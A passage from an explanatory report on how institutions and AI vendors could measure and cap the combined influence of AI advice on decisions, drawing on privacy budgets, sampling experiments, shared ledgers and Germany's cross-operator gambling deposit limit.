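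The results depend on data from one advertising company, Criteo, and probably understate the load when many companies use the system. The epochs lasted a day instead of a week because Criteo's device labels changed daily. The tests assume that attackers want to empty budgets rather than submit fake sales through bots, and Big Bird does not prevent such fake sales. It also does not protect an honest site that works with a malicious partner, since the partner can use up that site's quotas.

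### Adoption and the power of browser makers

W3C has adopted Big Bird's approach, with some changes. Its draft of 10 September 2026 has separate budgets, a global budget and impression-site quotas, but no separate conversion-site quota. It may not need one, since an advertising company's requests count against the budget of the site where the sale took place.

The standard is unfinished. The September version was a Working Draft, and W3C TAG's review was still open on 23 November. W3C's *Private Advertising Technology Working Group Charter* (2024) sets a goal of Candidate Recommendation, a later stage in W3C's process, and an end date of 30 November 2026. Tholoniat and colleagues have added Big Bird to a Firefox prototype. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* announces similar work for the software behind Chrome but gives no timetable.

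Critics object that whoever keeps track of the budget gains power over the market. In Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*, James Rosewell, co-founder of the pressure group Movement for an Open Web, argues that the system could give browser makers too much influence over how advertising is measured. The draft's editors work for Google, Meta and Mozilla, and Google both makes a browser and sells ads. In another Digiday article, *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C’s Attribution API*, the consultant Don Marti says the design would favour search, social and app-store advertising over ads on ordinary sites such as news sites.

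Aram Zucker-Scharff, who co-chairs the working group, told Digiday that everything the group does is public. That answers a charge of secrecy, but browser makers would still control the system once it was in use and choose the size of the budgets. The draft sets no common budget size, and its upper limit on ε, 4,294, is a by-product of how it stores numbers. When the W3C TAG questioned the weak minimum standards, Thomson replied that they were deliberate because browser makers wanted to compete on privacy.

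A TAG member offered a better defence, arguing that without a private way to measure ads, sites might tell people to switch to browsers that still allow tracking. The member also suggested that the standard could make Chrome's settings the minimum level of protection. This would limit browser makers' discretion, but Google would set the minimum.

### What carries over to AI advice

No published work applies this design to AI advice, so the comparison is an inference. The design's most useful feature is that every request passes through a single place. For the health authority, that place could be a gateway, software that carries all questions to the vendors and all their answers back to staff. The gateway could check each answer against the budgets before anyone saw it, and withhold any that would exceed one. It would miss advice that staff received by email or from a personal AI assistant.

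Quotas could also stop one vendor from using up the shared budget. But if the authority set a total of 1.5 for each decision and a quota of 0.5 for each vendor, a company that sold its advice under three names could still use the whole 1.5. False identities are harder to create in procurement than on the web, because the authority signs contracts and can ask who owns each vendor. The authority could also adapt Big Bird's cap by opening a vendor's quota only when an official asked that vendor a question, so that unsolicited messages could not use any of the budget.

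The charge against the budget is harder to adapt. A browser calculates it from three numbers in the request, but there is no formula for how far a paragraph of advice is from the baseline. The nearest equivalent to individual accounting would be to charge nothing for unread advice.

Advice also has no natural noise. With ε = 1 and each sale counted as one, the draft's noise has a standard deviation of about 3, which hardly matters in a total of 1,000 sales. Noise does more harm to a recommendation for a single purchase. Suppose a vendor always recommends one monitor, and its baseline policy would recommend that monitor 10% of the time. The gateway could add noise by sometimes replacing the vendor's answer with baseline advice. To bring ε down to 0.5, it would have to do this about 93% of the time, so staff would get the vendor's real answer in only about 7% of cases.

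There is also no equivalent of the all-zero report. One empty report makes little difference to a total from thousands of customers, and encryption prevents the shop from seeing that it is empty. An official who asks whether a monitor is faulty would notice if no answer came, and might approve the monitor anyway. If the baseline is competent advice, withholding an answer is also a departure from it. The gateway would need a substitute, such as advice from the authority's own staff, and someone would have to prepare it before the budget ran out.

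## How an institution could account for the AI advice it receives

An institution is the only party that deals with all of its vendors, so it is well placed to track their combined influence. It also makes the decisions, so it can compare what each vendor's AI advised with what staff did. Some US government agencies already have much of the necessary technology, but they use it to monitor usage and cost.

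### What US agencies record now

The US Office of Personnel Management gives every employee AI tools from six companies. MeriTalk's *OPM Gives Every Employee Access to 6 AI Tools Through OneGov* reports that more than 70% of staff actively use at least one. The agency's chief information officer wants employees to switch tools as vendors overtake each other, so one vendor's log may contain only some of the advice an employee receives.

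A shared gateway can record all the advice an institution receives from its AI vendors. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs one for federal agencies called USAi, which offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the platform logs each prompt, each response and the model requested. An agency's administrators can read its logs for a limited time before the system deletes them. The vendors cannot see the prompts or responses, so they could not total the advice themselves. GSA's dashboard covers topics, adoption and cost, but it does not connect responses to decisions.

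Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025. The inventory forms, which agencies filled in under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025), have a field for the vendor's name but none for how far the AI changed any decision. Agencies may report some common uses in bulk, including first drafts, summaries of long reports and AI features in word processors. In the blood-pressure monitor example, vendor A's summary and vendor B's draft specification could both be reported in bulk unless the agency classed them as high-impact.

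A use of AI counts as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not, and many cited this test. The test is poor for measuring combined influence because the outputs of three vendors could together determine a decision even if none of them was a principal basis for it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

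Inventories also go out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI in January 2026, but later that year FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the bureau had approved 139.

Rules on official records come closer to individual decisions. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains which prompts, outputs and logs agencies must keep. According to FedScoop's summary, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, agencies should keep AI material that they rely on in decisions or circulate to others, but can discard material for personal convenience, such as query results that nobody used. An influence accountant would need the unused results too, because a file containing only the advice that staff relied on would make every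 vendor look more influential than it was.

Many organisations keep even less. The National Law Review's *Litigation Minute* (2026) warns that AI tools may not save prompts and outputs by default, and that some audit logs exist only if an administrator sets them up.

### From a log to an estimate of influence

No institution is known to measure its vendors' combined influence on its decisions. The following procedure for the health authority is a proposal based on standard experimental methods:

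1. Route all vendors' advice through one gateway, which logs what each official opened and when.
2. Give each decision a reference number and require staff to attach it to every question they ask a vendor. Vendor A's clinical evidence and vendor C's bid scores then end up in the same file.
3. For a random sample of decisions, ask the official to record a judgement before seeing any advice and again after each vendor's advice.
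4. Leave AI out of another random sample entirely.
5. Estimate each vendor's effect, with a margin of error.
6. Charge the effect to a budget for that kind of decision.
7. If the total reaches the limit, follow a plan that the authority chose in advance.

The gateway should choose both samples, since officials might otherwise pick the easy cases.

In some hospitals, it is already normal to record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues give the example of ClearRead Xray, used by hundreds of institutions in 13 countries, which advises radiologists only after they have interpreted the image themselves. Recording a judgement first lets an institution compare the same official's answers on the same case before and after the advice, so it needs relatively few cases. However, people may defend an answer once they have written it down, or give it little thought if they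 know that advice is coming. Using the AI-free decisions avoids both problems, but it means comparing different cases, which requires a much larger sample.

The approximate sample size is:

n = 7.85 × V / d²

Here d is the shift the authority wants to detect, and V measures how much the results vary from case to case. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the authority approves or rejects clinics' requests for equipment and wants to detect a shift of 5 percentage points in the approval rate.

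- **Judgements before and after advice:** V is the share of judgements that change, minus d². If 15% change, V is 0.1475 and the authority needs about 460 requests.
- **Separate groups with and without AI:** V is the sum of the two groups' variances. If the approval rates are 50% and 55%, V is 0.4975 and the authority needs about 1,560 requests in each group.

Both figures assume the requests are independent. If 25 officials each judge about 20 requests, and the changes made by the same official have a correlation of 0.05, the first figure nearly doubles to about 900.

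For a single purchase, the authority would have to sample people instead of requests. It could ask officials to score a monitor out of 100, show them the advice and ask for a new score. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an average shift of 5 points takes 71 officials, and detecting one of 10 points takes 18.

### One quarter's accounts

All the figures in these accounts are invented. In one quarter, the authority decides 2,500 equipment requests. Officials record their judgements at each stage for 500 of them, decide 250 without AI and handle the other 1,750 in the usual way with AI. In the recorded sample, the officials would have approved 250 of the 500 requests before any advice. The vendors' advice then changed their judgements as follows:

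| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes from no to yes | 51 | 27 | 8 | 86 |
| Changes from yes to no | 26 | 7 | 18 | 51 |
| Net shift in approvals (percentage points) | +5.0 ± 3.4 | +4.0 ± 2.3 | −2.0 ± 2.0 | +7.0 |
| Charge at the best estimate | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Charge at the top of the margin | 8.4 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 18.7 |

The charges do not depend on the direction of influence, so vendor C's push towards rejection does not offset the others. If the authority's limit is 15 points, the vendors' combined influence is within it at the best estimate but over it at the top of the margin of error.

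The cautious figure is safer, and it gives the authority a reason to collect more data. With 2,000 recorded requests and the same pattern of changes, the margins would halve and the cautious total would fall to 14.8, just inside the limit. But if each official's changes are correlated, as in the earlier example, the margins for the 500 requests should be about 1.4 times as wide.

Officials approved 124 of the 250 requests in the AI-free sample (49.6%) and 1,001 of the 1,750 ordinary ones (57.2%). The difference is 7.6 points, plus or minus 6.6, which is consistent with the 7-point shift in the recorded sample. At this sampling rate, the authority would need about a year of AI-free decisions to detect a 5-point shift reliably.

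These accounts could miss a vendor's influence if the vendor moved approvals from one manufacturer to another without changing the total, so the authority should repeat the calculation for each manufacturer. A vendor's measured effect may also depend on the order in which officials read the advice. Vendor B's 4 points are its effect on officials who had already read vendor A's summary, and the effect might have been larger or smaller on officials who had not.

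### Budgets for different kinds of decision

A single limit for the whole authority would have to be very loose, while a separate limit for every decision would ignore how advice accumulates. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for organisations that publish many statistics about the same people. It applies several privacy budgets at once, and each release must fit within every budget that covers it. One example policy limits ε to 10 across all releases about a person, 3 for each highly sensitive attribute and 7 for each less sensitive one.

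The authority could likewise charge the monitor purchase to one budget for equipment and another for heart disease. It could also set a strict budget for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a clinic, and a looser one for all decisions, including those. Küchler and colleagues use this arrangement to allow higher privacy losses in some machine-learning projects. Their strict budget excludes those projects, while the looser one covers every release.

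Staff might avoid a full budget by labeling a decision differently. In DPolicy, each category also has wider versions that include loosely related data, and the authority could define its areas the same way.

### What happens at the limit

The authority would know a quarter's total only after the quarter had ended, so the result would mainly affect the next one. If it expects the vendors to have the same effect again, cautiously estimated at 18.7 points, it could stay within 15 points by using AI advice on a random 80% of requests, since 80% of 18.7 is just under 15. Staff would decide the other 500 requests without AI advice, which would also double the AI-free sample.

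For important decisions, officials who have not seen the AI advice could review the case. This is the most direct way to limit the vendors' influence, but it requires enough staff who can still do the work without AI. Consulting a human specialist or an existing guideline could also help, but a fourth AI vendor would only add to the vendors' combined influence.

Some purchases can wait until the next quarter. But delay favours whatever the authority already uses, so a vendor with ties to the current supplier could benefit from an exhausted budget. Delay is also unsafe if the advice is a warning about a faulty monitor. The authority should let such warnings through regardless of how much of the budget remains, and have staff check them independently.

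### Fixing the number of approvals in advance

An institution can also limit the effect of advice without measuring it. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, studied a decision maker who relies on a biased expert but knows neither the direction of the bias nor what evidence the expert could provide. They proved that the best protection against the worst case is a quota rule, in which the decision maker commits in advance to how often it will take each action. The expert's evidence then affects only which cases receive which action.

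In their model, the expert's payoff v from an action a in circumstances ω is:

v(a, ω) = u(a, ω) + b(a)

Here u is the decision maker's payoff and b is the expert's bias, which depends only on the action. If a quota fixes the share q(a) of cases that receive each action, the expert's average payoff from the bias is Σ q(a) × b(a), whatever evidence it provides. The expert can then do better only by increasing u, which is also what the decision maker wants.

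Suppose 60% of equipment requests deserve approval. Approving a deserving request is worth 1 to the authority, approving an undeserving one costs it 1, and rejecting a request is worth nothing. The vendor shares these values but also gains 2 from every approval. The average payoffs per request are:

| | Vendor reveals nothing | Vendor reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| No quota: authority | 0.2 | 0.6 |
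| No quota: vendor | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 64% quota: authority | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 64% quota: vendor | 1.41 | 1.84 |

Without a quota, the authority approves every request that is more likely than not to deserve approval. If the vendor reveals nothing, each request has a 60% chance of deserving approval, so the authority approves them all. The vendor therefore prefers to stay silent. With the quota, the vendor's bonus is 1.28 per request whatever it does, so it gains by helping the authority choose well.

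The quota is 64% instead of 60% because the authority does not know how much the vendor can tell it. A higher quota forces the authority to approve more requests that the evidence counts against, and a lower one forces it to reject more that look worthwhile. With these numbers, 64% balances the two risks. The authority then loses at most about 0.09 per request compared with what it could achieve if it knew the vendor's bias and available evidence. Without a quota, it could lose 0.4 per request.

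The theorem assumes a single expert, who chooses how to report evidence after learning the quota and then keeps to that choice. It also assumes that both sides agree in advance on how likely each set of circumstances is. If an outbreak suddenly made 90% of requests deserving, a 64% quota would reject many of them.

The assumption about bias also matters. If the vendor's gain from an approval depends on the merits of the request, a quota is still the best rule for the worst case, but Bergemann and colleagues show that it must suit the least informative evidence the vendor might provide. In this example, that could be no evidence at all, so the authority would approve every request and the vendor's advice would have no effect.

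The theorem does not cover several vendors, but a fixed approval rate prevents any number of them from changing how many requests the authority approves. They can still influence which requests it approves. The method also needs many similar decisions, so it would not help with a single decision such as whether to close a clinic.

### Advice that bypasses the gateway

Staff may consult AI systems that their employer has not approved. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, surveyed 357 physicians in late 2023 and early 2024. Some described using unauthorised AI as a colleague or a second opinion, for example on rare cases and possible diagnoses. An influence budget should cover such advice, but a hospital's own systems may have no record of it.

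More recent figures suggest that the practice is common:

- TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* cites a 2026 survey of 202 US health professionals, in which 72% said they turned to personal AI tools when official ones did not meet their needs.
- TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 20% of health professionals said they had used unauthorised tools.
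- Managers do it too. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, reports a survey in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations said they at least sometimes deployed AI without formal approval from their IT departments.

The companies behind these surveys sell health or security products, and the questions differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

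Approved tools may reduce the problem. TechTarget's *As genAI usage increases, health data exposure concerns rise* cites data from the security company Netskope showing that the use of personal AI apps in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year, while the use of employer-managed tools rose from 12% to 56%. But the share of users who switched between personal and work accounts rose from 5% to 10%. The official logs for these users could look complete but omit the most important advice.

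Unapproved advice also distorts the baseline. Suppose 20% of the authority's officials secretly consult an assistant before recording their first judgement, and the advice raises their approval rate by 10 points. The average of the supposedly unaided judgements will then be 2 points too high. If AI had moved approvals by 9 points, the accounts would show a net shift of only 7.

The authority could estimate how many staff use unapproved assistants without identifying them. In a randomised response survey, each official privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. If 35% of all answers are yes, the true share is 2 × (35% − 25%) = 20%. A yes is only three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so no single answer proves that an official uses an unapproved assistant. With 200 staff, however,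 the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

AI features in ordinary software are another gap. An official who decides a request "without AI" may still see an automatic email summary or a word processor's suggestions. The authority would have to switch these features off for the AI-free sample, or the comparison would cover only the three vendors' products.

The influence of AI is harder to measure when it comes through documents from outside the authority. If a manufacturer used AI to write its bid, officials will read the same text whether or not they use the authority's own AI tools, so comparing the two groups won't show how the manufacturer's AI affected them. The authority could ask bidders how they used AI, but this would identify a possible source of influence without measuring its size.

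### When staff have already absorbed the advice

Both samples use the staff's own judgement as the baseline, but years of AI advice may have changed that judgement. Suppose that when the vendors arrive, officials approve 50% of requests unaided and 57% with advice. Two years later, they approve 54% unaided and still 57% with advice. The measured influence has fallen from 7 points to 3, although approvals with advice are still 7 points above the original baseline.

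Part of that 4-point change might be useful learning. To investigate, the authority could keep a set of old requests with the judgements officials made before any vendor arrived, and ask current staff to decide the same cases. If their answers differ, specialists who have not used the vendors' products could check whether the new answers are better. The test would not separate the influence of AI from the influence of new research or policy changes. It would also become harder to repeat as specialists without AI experience became scarce.

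TechTarget's *Survey* describes a March 2026 survey of 355 physicians and nurses, in which 74% expected loss of skills to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. The survey did not test anyone's skills, but making decisions without AI would at least give staff some practice.

### Cost and surveillance

The main burden is staff time. If an unaided first judgement takes 20 minutes, the 500 recorded requests in the example take 167 hours. If deciding without AI takes an extra half hour, the 250 AI-free requests add another 125. The total of 292 hours is about 60% of one full-time official's quarter, for a single kind of decision. An institution with hundreds of AI systems could not do this for all of them, and would have to concentrate on areas where decisions are expensive or hard to reverse. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has 367 AI systems, according to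 *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026).

Cost can keep a useful check from being widely adopted. Wolczynski and colleagues note that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy but doubles the cost of diagnosis, and that the practice has not become common in the US. The gateway also costs money. FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reports that GSA now charges agencies a platform fee plus usage costs for USAi. An institution that already needs a gateway for security would pay extra only for the experiments.

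The accounts also require detailed records of what staff ask and how they change their minds. A manager could use them to find out who asks basic questions or defers to AI most often. Staff who fear this may switch to personal AI assistants, which would make the accounts less accurate.

Keeping better accounts may also expose more of these records to outsiders. GovExec (2026) quotes NARA's guidance that an audit trail of employees' AI use is not a federal record merely because a system retains it, but becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. NARA says that audit trails an agency captures and uses for official business are likely to be records. Logs used for influence accounts would probably qualify, and the public might then be able to request them. The National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* argues that US freedom of information law is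 most likely to cover AI conversations in systems that an agency manages. Companies face a similar risk in lawsuits. The National Law Review's *AI Chats Are Discoverable* describes a case in which a Delaware court repeatedly cited a chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT.

An institution could reduce these risks by replacing officials' names with codes, barring managers from using the logs in performance reviews and deleting conversation text after each quarter. It could keep the decision numbers, the vendors involved and the changes in judgement, which are enough to recalculate the totals in the example. But if a later investigation found that vendor A had been describing one manufacturer's trials too generously, the authority could no longer check which officials had read those descriptions or what the descriptions said.

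## Ledgers shared between vendors

Vendors know about some influence on an institution that its own accounts would not record. For example, Vendor A knows whether it also helped a manufacturer write its bid, or helped a national agency draft the guidelines that the health authority's staff follow. A shared ledger could count that help along with the messages that pass through the authority's gateway.

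No such ledger for AI advice is known to exist, so applying the following designs to vendors is an inference from privacy research and ordinary record-keeping. Suppose the authority sets a total of ε = 1.5 for the monitor purchase. Each vendor works out the ε of its own messages by comparing them with its baseline policy, which it can do without knowing how staff used them. The vendors could then keep within the total in four ways:

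| | Who writes | Who reads | What it reveals | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | each vendor, in its own log | only that vendor | nothing to the others | each vendor stops at its own share |
| Central ledger | every vendor | the body that runs it | everything to that body, and replies to the vendors | the body refuses the request |
| Distributed ledger | every vendor, if the entry passes the shared rules | every member | every entry, unless the vendors encrypt them | a shared program refuses the request |
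| Cryptographic total | every vendor, in scrambled pieces | nobody sees the separate amounts | only whether the limit has been reached | the vendors receive a "yes" and must stop |

### Fixed shares

With three vendors, each share is 0.5. The vendors do not have to communicate, and by the sum rule their total cannot exceed 1.5. However, any part of its share that a vendor doesn't use is wasted. If vendor A needs 0.7, vendor B needs 0.5 and vendor C needs 0.1, vendor A has to stop at 0.5, although the three together would have used 1.3.

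Pujol and colleagues describe a similar waste. Three analysts with equal shares of a privacy budget study US deaths from COVID-19 in 11 age groups. Two want the count for every group, and the third wants only the total. In the paper's figures, splitting the budget gives the first two about ten times as much error as pooling it, because the data holder uses budget on the same answers twice. The third analyst does slightly better with a split.

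Pujol and colleagues use this example to argue for two conditions. The sharing incentive requires that nobody do worse by joining the pool than by keeping their own share. Non-interference requires that a newcomer who brings a share of the budget not make any existing member worse off. A fixed split meets both conditions but is inefficient, while simple pooling can break both.

A fixed split also fails if nobody knows how many vendors there will be. If the authority hires a fourth vendor and gives it a quarter of 1.5, the total rises to 1.875 unless the other three give up part of their shares. The authority could instead write a smaller share than the last into each new contract. If B is the total budget and the jth vendor gets 6B/(π²j²), the shares never add up to more than B, however many vendors arrive. But the shares shrink quickly. With B = 1.5, the first vendor gets 0.91, the second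 0.23, the third 0.10 and the tenth less than 0.01.

### The race for the last 0.2

A central ledger avoids this waste because vendors draw on one balance. An auditor, a regulator or the authority itself could run it. But vendors can still exceed the limit if they check the balance at the same time. Suppose the vendors have used 1.3 of the 1.5 allowed, and vendors A and B both see 0.2 remaining. Each then sends a message that uses 0.2, which brings the total to 1.7, although both checked first and neither broke a rule. Ten vendors doing the same would exceed the limit by 1.8.

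The remedy is to reserve budget before using it:

1. A vendor asks to reserve the most that its answer could cost, say 0.2.
2. The ledger checks the balance and sets aside the 0.2 in a single step that no other request can interrupt. A request that arrives a moment later finds a balance of zero.
3. The vendor sends its answer to the authority.
4. The vendor reports the actual cost, say 0.15, and the ledger returns the other 0.05 to the balance.

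If an answer would use more of the budget than the vendor reserved, the vendor has to make a larger reservation before sending it. The ledger also needs a rule for vendors that never report back. If their reservations expired, a vendor could send its advice without reporting it and get its budget back. The safer rule is to treat the full reservation as used until the vendor shows that it sent nothing.

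Reservations prevent the overrun, but a refusal still reveals something about the other vendors' spending, which is the leak through a shared limit.

### Records that every member can check

A central ledger depends on the honesty of whoever runs it. A blockchain keeps copies of the record on many computers. Each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone with a copy can detect a change to an old entry. The computers also agree on the order of the entries, which settles the race between vendors A and B.

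Zhao, Zhao and colleagues built such a ledger for privacy budgets in *A Blockchain-Based Approach for Saving and Tracking Differential-Privacy Cost* (2020). It records the type of each question to a dataset, the noisy answer, the amount of noise and the privacy parameters, along with the remaining budget. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, rejects any question that would exceed that budget. They aimed to let people in the dataset check how its holder has used their information.

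The stored answers also save budget when someone asks the same question again:

- If the new request allows the same amount of noise, the system returns the old answer at no cost.
- If it allows more noise, the system adds some to the old answer, again at no cost.
- If it needs less noise, the system reuses part of the old noise and charges only for the improvement.

In the third case, the added cost is:

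Δ² × (1/σ_new² − 1/σ_old²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the most that one person can change the answer. Suppose Δ = 1 and the noise falls from σ = 2 to σ = 1. Two separate answers would have a total privacy loss of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, but with reuse the total is 1, the same as if the analyst had asked only for the more accurate answer. These losses are in units of ε squared, so reuse lowers ε by about 11%.

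Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 survey records with a budget of ε = 8. After 150 requests, it had used about 52% less privacy budget than a system without reuse, with similar accuracy. But the requests covered only five questions, so nearly all of them were repeats, and reuse saves no budget on a new question. Delays also rose sharply at around 60 queries, on a test network that added a new block every 15 seconds. An official would notice a wait that long before each answer from a vendor.

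*Blockchain-Based Differential Privacy Cost Management System* (Leong, Zhao and Zhao, 2020) describes a demonstration of the same approach. The user clicks one of a set of buttons to choose a question, and the page shows the answer, how much of the privacy budget it used, and how much remains. This would be harder for advice, because officials do not choose from a short list of questions.

An open ledger is useful for a public dataset but awkward for competing companies. Islam, Rehmani and Chen (2022), in *Differentially Private Enhanced Permissioned Blockchain for Private Data Sharing in Industrial IoT*, point out that when every member's computer runs the smart contract, spending from the privacy budget may become visible to all of them. Their design, for firms in a supply chain, admits only approved members. It reuses answers, which cut use of the privacy budget by 36% in their tests.

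Vendors could use a ledger of this kind to count a repeated answer only once. If vendor B passes on an answer that vendor A has already given to the same question, matching fingerprints of the two texts would show this without revealing the words. However, a blockchain protects only the entries that vendors make, so it cannot detect a message that a vendor never recorded.

### Totals that nobody can see

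With secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, vendors can add up their spending without showing it to each other. Suppose vendors A, B and C have used 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40. They count in hundredths, and whenever a sum reaches 1,000 they keep only the last three digits. Each vendor splits its number into three random-looking pieces and sends one to each of three computers:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum (last three digits) |
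|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 412 | 905 | 713 | 030 |
| Vendor B | 128 | 377 | 545 | 050 |
| Vendor C | 861 | 094 | 085 | 040 |
| Total | 401 | 376 | 343 | 120 |

Each computer adds up its own column. The three totals sum to 120, so the vendors have used 1.20 together. Even if two computers combined their columns, they could not work out how much any one vendor has used.

Publishing the total could still reveal too much. If only two vendors took part, each could subtract its own amount and learn the other's. The computers can instead compare the hidden total with the limit and reveal only whether the total exceeds it.

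A vendor that can keep asking whether a certain amount would fit can defeat this protection, because it can halve the range of possible balances with each question. There are 151 possible balances between 0 and 1.50, so eight questions are enough to find the right one. The calculation also accepts whatever the vendors enter. If vendor A used 0.50 and enters 0.10, the total will be wrong, and the secrecy makes the error harder to find.

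### Why vendors might not cooperate

Every vendor gains by underreporting, because it can then give more advice under the same limit. The authority could audit a sample of messages and fine vendors for false entries. To deter cheating, the fine must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If hiding some advice is worth $5,000 to a vendor and audits catch 4% of such cases, the fine must be more than $125,000. Proving that an entry was false would also be hard, since the vendor could dispute which baseline is right.

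A shared balance also rewards vendors for using it early. Vendor A could use 1.2 in the first week and leave 0.3 for everyone else, or reserve budget that it does not need. As a compromise based on the non-interference condition, the authority could guarantee each of three vendors 0.3 and put the remaining 0.6 in a common pool. Vendor A could then take at most 0.9, and vendors B and C would each still have 0.3. Towards the end of the period, the authority could release any unused guarantees into the pool.

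The ledger is commercially sensitive. A list of entries for the health authority would show vendor B that the authority is vendor A's customer and roughly how much advice vendor A gives it. Replacing names with codes would help, but a burst of entries on the day a tender opens could still reveal the customer. Rivals that share such records may also face questions under competition law.

Vendors may also disagree about who counts as one vendor. A company could legally increase its share by splitting into several brands, much as an attacker can use Sybil identities to empty a shared budget. Suppose two companies each have a share of 0.75. If one splits into three brands and the authority recognises all three, each of the four vendors gets 0.375, so the company that split controls 1.125 and its rival only 0.375.

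### Germany's limit on gambling deposits

Germany has run a central ledger across competing companies for several years. People who gamble online must set a monthly limit on their deposits, which covers all licensed operators together and normally cannot exceed €1,000. The rules are in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 6c Selbstlimitierung; Limitdatei für Glücksspiele im Internet*, part of a treaty between the German states. Each deposit goes through these steps:

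1. The player makes a final request to deposit, say, €300 with an operator.
2. Before completing the deposit, the operator sends the player's identity and the amount to a central file that the regulator keeps.
3. If the €300 fits within the player's limit, the file immediately records it as a deposit and the operator can accept it.
4. If it does not fit, the operator must refuse. The file reports how much of the limit is left, and the player can make a new request for a smaller amount.

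The check and the entry happen in one step, so two operators cannot both accept a player's last €200. A companion file uses the same method to stop people from gambling with two operators at once. Under the rule published on Gesetze Bayern, it marks a player as active in the same step that confirms they are not active elsewhere.

An operator may send a request only after the player has asked to make a deposit, and any request that fits within the limit uses up part of it. These rules discourage operators from testing the balance with repeated requests, and a cryptographic total for vendors would need similar ones. Operators also learn little about their rivals, because the replies cover only the player's limit, not where the player has deposited money.

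A player can lower the limit at once but has to wait seven days to raise it. The regulator must delete the deposit amounts soon after the month ends, but a ledger of influence would have to keep its entries longer so that an accountant could recalculate old totals.

The limit applies to the player, so it doesn't matter whether two brands have the same owner. An authority could likewise avoid the dispute about who counts as one vendor by setting only a total for itself and no separate shares. It would still have to ensure that every vendor recognised the authority's departments as parts of the same institution.

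Separate limits cause trouble again when players have permission to deposit more than €1,000. The regulator, the Gemeinsame Glücksspielbehörde der Länder (GGL), gives an example in its *Häufig gestellte Fragen zu den Anforderungen bei der Festsetzung eines abweichenden Höchstbetrages* (2024), a set of answers for operators. Operator Z has raised a player's deposit limit to €8,000, so it must also cap the player's monthly losses, here at €1,600. The player then deposits €2,000 with operator X. X knows only that the player's limit must be at least €2,000, so it sets its own loss cap of €1,000. Because deposits are totalled across operators but losses are not, the player could lose €2,600 in a month, €1,000 more than Z's cap.

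Players can enforce the deposit limit in court. In July 2025, a regional court in Bavaria ordered an operator that had not applied the limit to pay a player €15,214 plus interest (LG Memmingen, 2025). The case went to a higher court in Munich, which ruled in January 2026, and has since gone to the Federal Court of Justice. In a 2026 judgment in the Gesetze Bayern database, a court held that breaking the limit makes the gambling contracts void, so players can reclaim their stakes. An institution's contracts could similarly let it reclaim fees from a vendor that hid its advice. But the institution would have to prove influence, which is harder than proving a deposit with a bank statement.

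### Does the German limit work?

The system works as a ledger. According to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026), it handled data from more than 60 operators and about five million players in 2025. The standard deposit limit was still €1,000 in July 2026, but players who documented the source of their money could get permission to deposit up to €10,000. Freistaat Sachsen's *Zweiter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung des Glücksspielstaatsvertrags 2021* (2026), an amendment the states signed in March, leaves the limit unchanged.

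There is less evidence on whether the limit reduces harm. *Update 2025*, a review for the German health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium), examined 42 studies of ways to protect online gamblers. It concludes that limits can work in principle and recommends binding limits, mainly on money. Only ten of the studies had a low risk of bias, and the summary gives no separate result for limits that cover several operators. In March 2026, GGL was still waiting for the results of its own study of player protection (SBC News, 2026). Germany's states must publish their full evaluation of the treaty by 31 December 2026 (Länder, 2024).

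The main objection is that a limit on licensed operators sends heavy gamblers to unlicensed ones. SBC News reports that, according to several organisations, less than half of online gambling in Germany now takes place with licensed operators. Trade bodies use this argument to call for looser rules, so they have an interest in it, and other restrictions could also explain the shift. Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel's *Newsletter August 2026* (2026) reports a hint of the same effect in Sweden, where people who gambled outside the licensed system most often said they did so because they had excluded themselves from it, though only 53 people answered the question.

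A ledger for AI advice could have the same problem. If participating vendors stopped answering when the total reached 1.5, officials might turn to personal assistants from vendors that had never joined.

### Why money and doses are easier to count

US states run a second kind of shared ledger, the prescription monitoring programme. Pharmacies report the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense to a state database, and a doctor can check what a patient has received through other doctors before writing a prescription. When the total is high, the doctor generally still decides whether to prescribe, and the database does not automatically block the prescription. An institution could likewise have a person decide what to do when its vendors' combined influence reaches the limit.

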